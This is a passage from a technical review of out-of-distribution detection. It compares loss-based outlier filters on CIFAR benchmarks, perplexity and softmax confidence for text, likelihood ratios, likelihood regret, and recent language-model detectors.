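Abbas and colleagues cite LoD but do not test it. As with SAL, an indirect comparison is possible, because all the papers use the same small network and the same split of CIFAR-100. These are the FPR95 results at π = 0.5:

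| Method | Places | Textures | Average of five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| WOODS | 21.87% | 9.95% | 6.74% |
| Medix | 15.99% | 8.02% | 5.03% |
| SAL | 1.27% | 5.64% | 1.40% |
| LoD | 1.53% | 3.72% | 1.05% |

(The Medix average comes from its five individual results. The printed average is 5.42%.)

On places, WOODS and Medix are both well behind SAL and LoD. With CIFAR-10 as the inliers, Medix averages 0.80% and WOODS 3.40%.

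The choice of network can change these results a lot. When Abbas and colleagues switched to the larger ResNet-50, Medix's FPR95 on Places fell from 15.99% to 4.13%, while WOODS's rose from 21.87% to 47.85%. The larger network may suit Medix better, or WOODS may have needed different settings. Either way, a ranking from one small network may not hold for another network. Geng and colleagues tested LoD on larger networks and found that detection improved slightly, but they did not rerun the other methods on them.

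Medix also depends more than LoD on knowing how many outliers the pool contains. Its filter removes a fixed number of images, k, in each round, whereas LoD's K-means step needs no such number. With CIFAR-100 as the inliers and house numbers as the outliers, k = 20,000 worked best. If the pool contained all 25,000 unlabelled inliers and as many outliers, the first round would have removed about as many images as there were outliers. Halving k raised FPR95 only from 0.16% to 0.68%, but house numbers are easy to detect.

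LoD's tests all use small images and at most 100 known classes. The ImageNet tests by Abbas and colleagues and the apple-leaf tests by Shah go beyond these conditions, but neither measures a loss gap. The loss gap's large advantage on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to large images, many classes or a specialised field.

### Does an extra class only catch familiar outliers?

Li and colleagues object that adding a class for outliers works only if the outliers in training closely resemble those the network meets in use. They trained a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, plus an outlier class of cups and skyscrapers. They then tested it on the remaining CIFAR-100 classes and used a language model to measure how similar these were to the training classes. The network identified bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as outliers, but it often missed hamsters and mice, which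 resemble porcupines more than cups or skyscrapers.

This is a severe test because two kinds of object can't represent everything else in the world. Li and colleagues accept that a class for "anything else" can work if its examples share some structure and represent the outliers expected in use. They consider these conditions unrealistic for applications such as self-driving cars, where each unfamiliar object may differ from the last.

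For LoD, the objection applies to the second stage, which has to judge new images, and not to the filter.

Geng and colleagues compared LoD, SAL and WOODS using a pool that mixed CIFAR-10 inliers with outliers from a varied collection of random photographs. They used 25,000 of the collection's 300,000 images, because the full collection would have outnumbered the pool's inliers 12 to 1. The test outliers came from the five usual datasets, none of which was in the pool. The average FPR95 was 5.67% for LoD, 8.08% for SAL and 9.76% for WOODS. LoD had the lowest FPR95 on all five datasets, though it beat SAL by only 0.06 percentage points on one version of LSUN.

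These results show that a detector can recognise outliers from datasets it has never seen, at least if its pool is varied. But LoD's FPR95 was about twelve times as high as the 0.48% it achieved when the pool and the test outliers matched. The test outliers were also mostly far from the known classes, and a varied pool is likely to cover such outliers. Li and colleagues' hamsters and mice, in contrast, were closer to a known class than to the training outliers.

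The same experiment is less useful for comparing LoD with confidence. Outlier Exposure had an FPR95 of 56.53%, worse than the 50.04% of plain MSP, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 83.04%. With the full collection of photographs, Du and colleagues had found an average FPR95 of about 18% for it and an accuracy of 94.21%. The results for SAL and WOODS changed far less between the two experiments, so the settings for Outlier Exposure may have been unsuitable for the smaller pool.

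A second experiment used CIFAR-100 as the inliers and two versions of Tiny ImageNet, one cropped and one resized, as the outliers. With cropped images in the pool and resized ones in the test, FPR95 was 23.54% for LoD and 43.11% for SAL. With the two versions swapped, it was 9.67% for LoD and 19.30% for SAL. LoD clearly did better, but the outliers in the pool and the test came from the same collection and differed mainly in whether they were cropped or resized. If that difference is enough to make LoD miss almost a quarter of the outliers, Li and colleagues' objection has some force even for LoD.

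Neither experiment covers the case that worries the researchers most, a new class that resembles a known one and is missing from the unlabelled pool. The CIFAR-10 benchmark could test this with a small change, by putting two of the four new classes into the pool and using only the other two as test outliers.

### Is the loss filter itself better?

Measuring how much the loss contributes would require applying different filters to the same pool and training the same second stage on each set of candidates. Du and colleagues did part of this experiment when they replaced SAL's filter with the length of a gradient, as did Abbas and colleagues when they replaced the median in Medix with MSP. Detection got much worse in both cases, so the filter matters, but neither group tried a training loss.

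SAL and LoD come closest to a direct comparison because LoD copies the design of SAL's second stage. But the second stages may still have differed on the hard benchmarks, where Geng and colleagues ran SAL from its released code. Du and colleagues give SAL's loss for separating inliers from candidates ten times the weight of the classification loss, and Geng and colleagues mention no such weight for LoD. Some of the difference between 12.95% and 2.56% on CIFAR-10 could therefore come from the second stage.

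The final FPR95 also reveals surprisingly little about the filter. Du and colleagues measured SAL's filtering errors for CIFAR-100 and textures at several outlier shares. The fourth column, calculated from those errors, gives the share of candidates that really are outliers:

| π | Outliers missed | Inliers flagged | True outliers among candidates | Final FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 37% | 3.1% | 52% | 5.77% |
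| 0.1 | 30% | 3.7% | 68% | 5.73% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 4.7% | 94% | 5.64% |
| 0.9 | 26% | 4.8% | 99% | 5.88% |

Almost half of the candidates are inliers at π = 0.05 and almost none at π = 0.9, yet the final detector performs about the same. This casts doubt on Abbas and colleagues' claim that the MSP filter performs poorly because inliers contaminate its candidates. They contrast this contamination with an error rate of only 12.5% for Medix, but that figure comes from an artificial two-dimensional example, not from the image pools. An MSP filter may well let in more inliers than SAL's does, but it may also perform poorly because the only outliers it selects are those the classifier is unsure about, so the detector never learns from the confidently misclassified ones.

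LoD's FPR95 on textures at π = 0.9 is 2.78%, less than half of SAL's. LoD may catch some of the 26% of outliers that SAL misses, or its second stage may train better. The difference can't come from cleaner candidates, because 99% of SAL's candidates are already outliers.

A full comparison would filter the same pool separately by MSP, SAL's gradient score, Medix's median and recorded loss. For each filter, it would report the final FPR95 and the filter's errors, sorted by the classifier's confidence. Another run should give the second stage all the true outliers. If FPR95 on Tiny ImageNet still stayed near 45%, a better filter could not lower it much, and the second stage would have to change.

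## Does a loss beat confidence when training includes no outliers?

LoD needs an unlabelled pool that contains outliers. Someone who has only inliers can still train a generative model and use its loss, the negative log-likelihood −log p(x), which should be low for inputs that resemble the training data and high for all others. For text, this loss usually detects changes of subject or style better than softmax confidence does, but in the most direct comparison it was worse at detecting new classes. It also has biases, and for some kinds of input it is almost always lower for outliers than for inliers.

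### Perplexity against MSP

That comparison is in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. Its generative model is GPT-2, a small language model that predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. The researchers trained it further on the inliers' text, without labels, and scored each text by its perplexity:

perplexity(x) = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)))

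Here T is the number of tokens. If the model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the average loss is 1.04 and the perplexity is 2.83.

Perplexity uses the average loss per token because every extra token adds to the total loss. When the inliers were long IMDB film reviews and the outliers were the one- or two-sentence reviews of SST-2, the total loss had an AUROC near 0. The inliers were longer, so nearly all of them had a higher total loss than nearly all the outliers.

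The competing score was the MSP of RoBERTa, a classifier of about the same size, trained on the same inliers with their labels. There were 14 pairs of datasets. In two of them the outliers belonged to new classes, and in the other 12 the task stayed the same but the text came from another source. The table gives AUROC for eight of the pairs:

| Inliers | Outliers | Perplexity | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
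| Five news topics | 36 other news topics | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Four DBPedia classes | Ten other DBPedia classes | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| SST-2 film reviews | IMDB film reviews | 0.979 | 0.662 |
| SST-2 film reviews | Yelp business reviews | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| IMDB film reviews | Yelp business reviews | 0.779 | 0.671 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | Multi-NLI sentence pairs | 0.967 | 0.756 |
| Multi-NLI sentence pairs | SNLI sentence pairs | 0.757 | 0.561 |
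| Multi-NLI sentence pairs | RTE sentence pairs | 0.680 | 0.765 |

Softmax confidence (MSP) did better than perplexity on both dataset pairs with new classes. Perplexity did better on 11 of the other 12 pairs, and its AUROC averaged 0.879 over the 12, against 0.674 for MSP. The exception was Multi-NLI against RTE. RTE has two labels instead of three, so the labels change a little as well as the text. But this can't be the whole explanation, because perplexity was well ahead on SNLI against RTE, and SNLI also has three labels.

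The evidence on new classes is thin. It comes from two dataset pairs, and the result for one of them depends on the measure. On DBPedia, MSP had the higher AUROC, but perplexity raised fewer false alarms at a threshold that caught 95% of the outliers. The two models also differ in more than their scores. With models about three times as large, RoBERTa's confidence nearly caught up with perplexity on IMDB against Yelp, perhaps because the larger network had learned some background features. The result for new news topics hardly changed.

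Many of perplexity's successes are also of limited use. The SST-2 classifier was right on 93.8% of SST-2 reviews and 94.4% of Yelp reviews, so a detector that rejects Yelp reviews mostly discards correct answers. Detection is more useful when accuracy drops. A classifier trained on SNLI fell from 90.1% accuracy on SNLI to 67.5% on RTE, and perplexity separated the two datasets with an AUROC of 0.946. When outliers belong to a new class, the classifier is always wrong about them, so using confidence to catch one always prevents an error.

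### Noise from irrelevant features

A density depends on every feature, including background features that don't affect softmax confidence. This helps when the background changes but adds noise when the background stays the same. The same researchers' artificial two-class problem, mentioned earlier, shows both effects.

In one version, 40 of each input's 200 features depend on the label. Those 40 average +1 in one class and −1 in the other, while the remaining 160 average 0. Every feature has a standard deviation of 1. To imitate new classes, the researchers moved some of the label-dependent features to other positions.

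Suppose 20 of the classifier's 40 features move. The classifier in effect adds up all 40. For the first class, the sum averages 40 for inliers and 20 for outliers, with a standard deviation of 6.3, which gives an AUROC of about 0.99. The density depends on the squared distance to the class centre over all 200 features. This distance averages 200 for inliers and 240 for outliers, but the standard deviations are 20 and 24, so the AUROC is only about 0.90.

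If the label features stay the same and each of the 160 background features shifts by 0.5, the squared distances again average 200 and 240. The density therefore still reaches 0.90, but confidence drops to chance.

Experiments on real text followed the same pattern. When the researchers appended text from Wikipedia to the inliers and online comments to the outliers, perplexity separated the two groups better as the additions got longer. Confidence detected outliers better as the researchers moved more news topics from the known classes to the new ones.

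### Where both scores fail

Challenge datasets contain examples that people or programs have written to expose a model's weaknesses. The researchers tested both scores on eight of them. The table gives AUROC for five, with Multi-NLI as the inliers in all but the last row:

| Outliers | Perplexity | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| HANS: template sentences that share many words | 0.983 | 0.550 |
| "and true is true" added five times | 0.196 | 0.516 |
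| A word replaced by its antonym | 0.045 | 0.553 |
| Numerical reasoning | 0.275 | 0.758 |
| IMDB reviews edited to reverse the opinion | 0.535 | 0.637 |

Confidence did poorly on HANS because of a shortcut that works in the training data. If two sentences share most of their words, the first often implies the second, so a classifier can learn to predict "entailment" from the overlap alone. The classifier stays confident on HANS pairs that have this overlap but no entailment.

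Perplexity's worst results come from repetition. In the antonym test, the second sentence nearly copies the first, so the model can predict most of its words. Perplexity's AUROC was 0.045, which means the outlier had the lower perplexity in more than 95% of pairs of one outlier and one normal example. A simple word-count classifier trained on examples of both groups reached 0.973, so these outliers are not inherently hard to recognise. Reversing the perplexity score would fix this test but ruin the results on HANS.

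### Why simple inputs look familiar

A low loss means that an input is easy to predict, not that it is typical. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a normal series of 100 tosses has about 60 heads and an average loss of 0.67 per toss. A series of 100 heads has a loss of only 0.51 per toss, the lowest possible, although the coin would almost never produce it.

Images have the same problem. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues found that generative models trained on CIFAR-10 gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10's own images, as Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) recount in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*. A model trained on images of clothing likewise gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than the clothing. According to Li and colleagues, models of this kind mostly capture how neighbouring pixels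 relate and little of what the image shows. In a smooth image, each pixel is easy to predict from its neighbours.

One could instead flag inputs whose loss is unusually high or low, which would catch the 100 heads. Li and colleagues object that "typical" depends on what one measures. Nearly all samples from a standard normal distribution in d dimensions lie about √d from the origin, so the origin is very untypical in its distance. But its coordinates average 0, as one would expect of a sample.

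Detection also depends on how much detail the model learns. Li and colleagues imagine a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common and the model learns the frequency of each breed, a typical dog gets a hundredth of the probability of a typical cat. A model that ignores breeds would be better for finding animals other than dogs and cats, but not for finding a new breed of dog.

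### Better density models can detect worse

Li and colleagues found that a better model of p(x) often doesn't give better detection, which suggests that an imperfect estimate of p(x) isn't the only problem. They modelled each class in an ImageNet classifier's features as a bell-shaped cluster. When they gradually replaced the measured shape of the clusters with a sphere, the model fitted the inliers worse but got steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD.

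They also trained models of different sizes on photographs of celebrities' faces and used CIFAR-10 as the outliers. The models that fitted the faces worst detected outliers poorly, so a detector needs to fit its training data to some degree. Beyond a certain point, however, a better fit made detection worse.

The same problem occurred with a much more capable model, the Diffusion Transformer, which generates images. Its training loss measures how well it removes noise added to an image. Li and colleagues used a version trained on ImageNet and scored images by this loss. The loss detected iNaturalist's nature photographs reasonably well but failed badly on Textures. The model could often restore noisy textures accurately despite never having trained on them, so their loss was low.

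An example with one number per input shows why even a perfect p(x) isn't enough. Li and colleagues draw the inliers from N(0, 1), a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the outliers from N(2, 1). The true inlier density is the same at x = 2 and x = −2, about 0.054, so it ranks the two inputs as equally suspicious. The ratio of the two densities is

p_out(x) / p_in(x) = exp(2x − 2)

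The ratio is 7.4 at x = 2 and 0.0025 at x = −2. If both groups are equally common, the first input is probably an outlier and the second is almost certainly an inlier. Ranking by the true p(x) gives an AUROC of 0.855, while ranking by the ratio gives 0.921.

Li and colleagues point out that a model that describes the inliers very badly can match the better result. If the model places the inliers' mean far below zero, its density falls steadily from left to right across the data, so it ranks the inputs in the same order as the ratio does.

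The wrong model works only because its error happens to be in the right direction. If the outliers came from N(−2, 1) instead, its AUROC would be 0.079, while the true density's would still be 0.855. Nobody can know the right direction without some idea of what the outliers look like, so this result is not a reason to train bad models.

A density also depends on how the data is represented. If inliers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, every value has the same density. Squaring each value makes the density 5 at 0.01 and 0.5 at 1, so the same inputs are now ranked. The ratio avoids this problem because a change of representation multiplies both densities by the same factor.

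### Likelihood ratios

The ratio p_out / p_in gives the best possible detector, but someone with only inliers doesn't know p_out and has to substitute something for it. On this view, using p(x) alone in effect assumes that outliers are spread evenly over all possible inputs, even random strings of letters. Zhang and colleagues list several earlier substitutes, including a model of background statistics and a data-compression program. With the compression program, an image no longer seems more likely to be an inlier just because it is simple.

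Zhang and colleagues use a large language model from before its training on the inliers. Their score is

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_tuned(x)

where the tuned model is the same model after further training on inliers. The logarithm of S is the tuned model's loss minus the base model's loss. Suppose a short outlier has a total loss of 40 under the tuned model and 38 under the base model, and a long inlier has 900 and 1,000. The raw loss makes the inlier look far stranger, but the differences are +2 and −100, which is the right order.

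They tested this with long newsgroup posts as the inliers and SST-2's short reviews as the outliers. The likelihood under a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.008, the ratio had 1.000, and a baseline using an ordinary classifier had 0.981. The raw likelihood did poorly mainly because the texts differed in length. Perplexity corrects for length, so the ratio would improve less on perplexity than on the raw likelihood. But the ratio also did better on short requests to digital assistants, where the texts should differ less in length.

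*Trust The Typical* (2026) objects that such ratios take a lot of compute, because they require running two models, and that they assume the base model covers every kind of anomaly. The compute is less of a problem for someone who already has both models, but the assumption has failed in practice. With ordinary text messages as the inliers and spam as the outliers, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.960 for the raw likelihood. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the deliberate misspellings in spam are unlike normal language, so the base model also assigns them a low likelihood. For spam in the Enron emails, the ratio did far better than the raw likelihood, at 0.991 against 0.721.

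The ratio also does poorly on very short inputs. When the inliers were school mathematics problems and the outliers were general-knowledge questions, the ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of 0.112. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the tuned model write an answer and included it in the score. A model tuned for mathematics tends to give odd answers to other questions, such as calculating a percentage when asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants. Using the ratio for the answer given the question raised the AUROC to 0.688.

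But that same ratio had an AUROC of only 0.392 on general-knowledge questions for a model tuned on legal text, while the ratio for the answer alone had an AUROC of 0.908. The best version of the ratio depends on the model, and choosing it requires known outliers.

### Likelihood regret

Likelihood regret replaces the second model with a refitted copy of the first. For each new input, one adjusts the trained model to fit that single input as well as possible and measures how much the loss falls:

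regret(x) = log p_refitted(x) − log p(x)

A model trained on inliers should already fit a new inlier nearly as well as it can, so refitting it to that input changes the loss little. Refitting to an outlier should lower the loss more. Suppose refitting lowers the loss from 2.0 to 0.5 on a plain outlier image and from 5.0 to 4.8 on a detailed inlier. Ranking by the original loss would make the outlier look more familiar. Ranking by regret, the drop in loss after refitting, gives the correct order, with 1.5 for the outlier and 0.2 for the inlier.

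The method depends on limiting how far the model can change. If refitting reduced every input's loss to the same value, the regret would equal the original loss minus a constant and would rank inputs exactly as the original loss does. This happens in the N(0, 1) example. Moving the mean to x gives every x the same density, so the regret is x²/2 and the AUROC stays at 0.855. With a variational autoencoder, one can limit the change by refitting only the encoder. Refitting also takes many training steps for each input.

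### Do newer language models change the picture?

Newer tests support part of the pattern, but they don't repeat the comparison between perplexity and MSP. Those by Zhang and colleagues come closest for new classes. They used three collections of requests to digital assistants, with some kinds of request held out as outliers. The last column shows an earlier method that uses the inliers' class labels and measures distances between features. The table gives AUROC:

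| Dataset | Llama 2 likelihood | Llama 2 ratio | Method with class labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.960 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| SNIPS | 0.912 | 0.993 | 0.978 |
| CLINC150 | 0.821 | 0.917 | 0.982 |

The method with labels beats the raw likelihood on all three datasets, even though it uses an older and much smaller kind of model. This fits the earlier finding that labels help to detect new classes, although the method isn't a confidence score. The ratio closes most of the gap on ROSTD and beats the method with labels on SNIPS. It stays well behind on CLINC150, which has 150 known classes and therefore the most information in its labels. A larger, 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model did no better there, scoring 0.915.

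Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) report much weaker results for perplexity in *AP-OOD* when the domain changes. They trained one model to summarise news articles and another to translate English into French, then tested both on text from other sources. For summarisation, perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.638, and its AUROC on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail was 0.417, which is worse than chance. The entropy of the model's predictions averaged 0.793. For translation, perplexity did better than entropy, with an AUROC of 0.723 compared with 0.691.

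These results are consistent with the earlier ones because the two perplexities measure different things. GPT-2's perplexity was the loss on the input text, whereas Hofmann and colleagues computed the loss using the model's own output as the target. Like a classifier's loss against its own prediction, this is a confidence score, and it has the same weakness. An article has many good summaries, so the model can be unsure of its words even when the article is familiar. Translation leaves less choice, which is how Hofmann and colleagues explain the better result there.

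Their own method, AP-OOD, compares the model's internal representations of the input's tokens with those of the inliers. On summaries, it reached an average AUROC of 0.989 without outliers in training. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) had already found that distances between such representations detect far outliers almost perfectly in LLaMA models of every size, even without further training. Only the largest model, with 65 billion parameters, also detected near outliers well without further training.

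A language model can also judge the input directly. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026), Claude received the list of known classes in CLINC150 and caught 85.6% of the requests that fitted none of them, against 58.1% for a trained RoBERTa classifier. But the reported scores imply that about 84% of the requests Claude rejected were outliers, compared with about 98% for RoBERTa. RoBERTa would catch more outliers if it were set to reject more requests, but it would also raise more false alarms.
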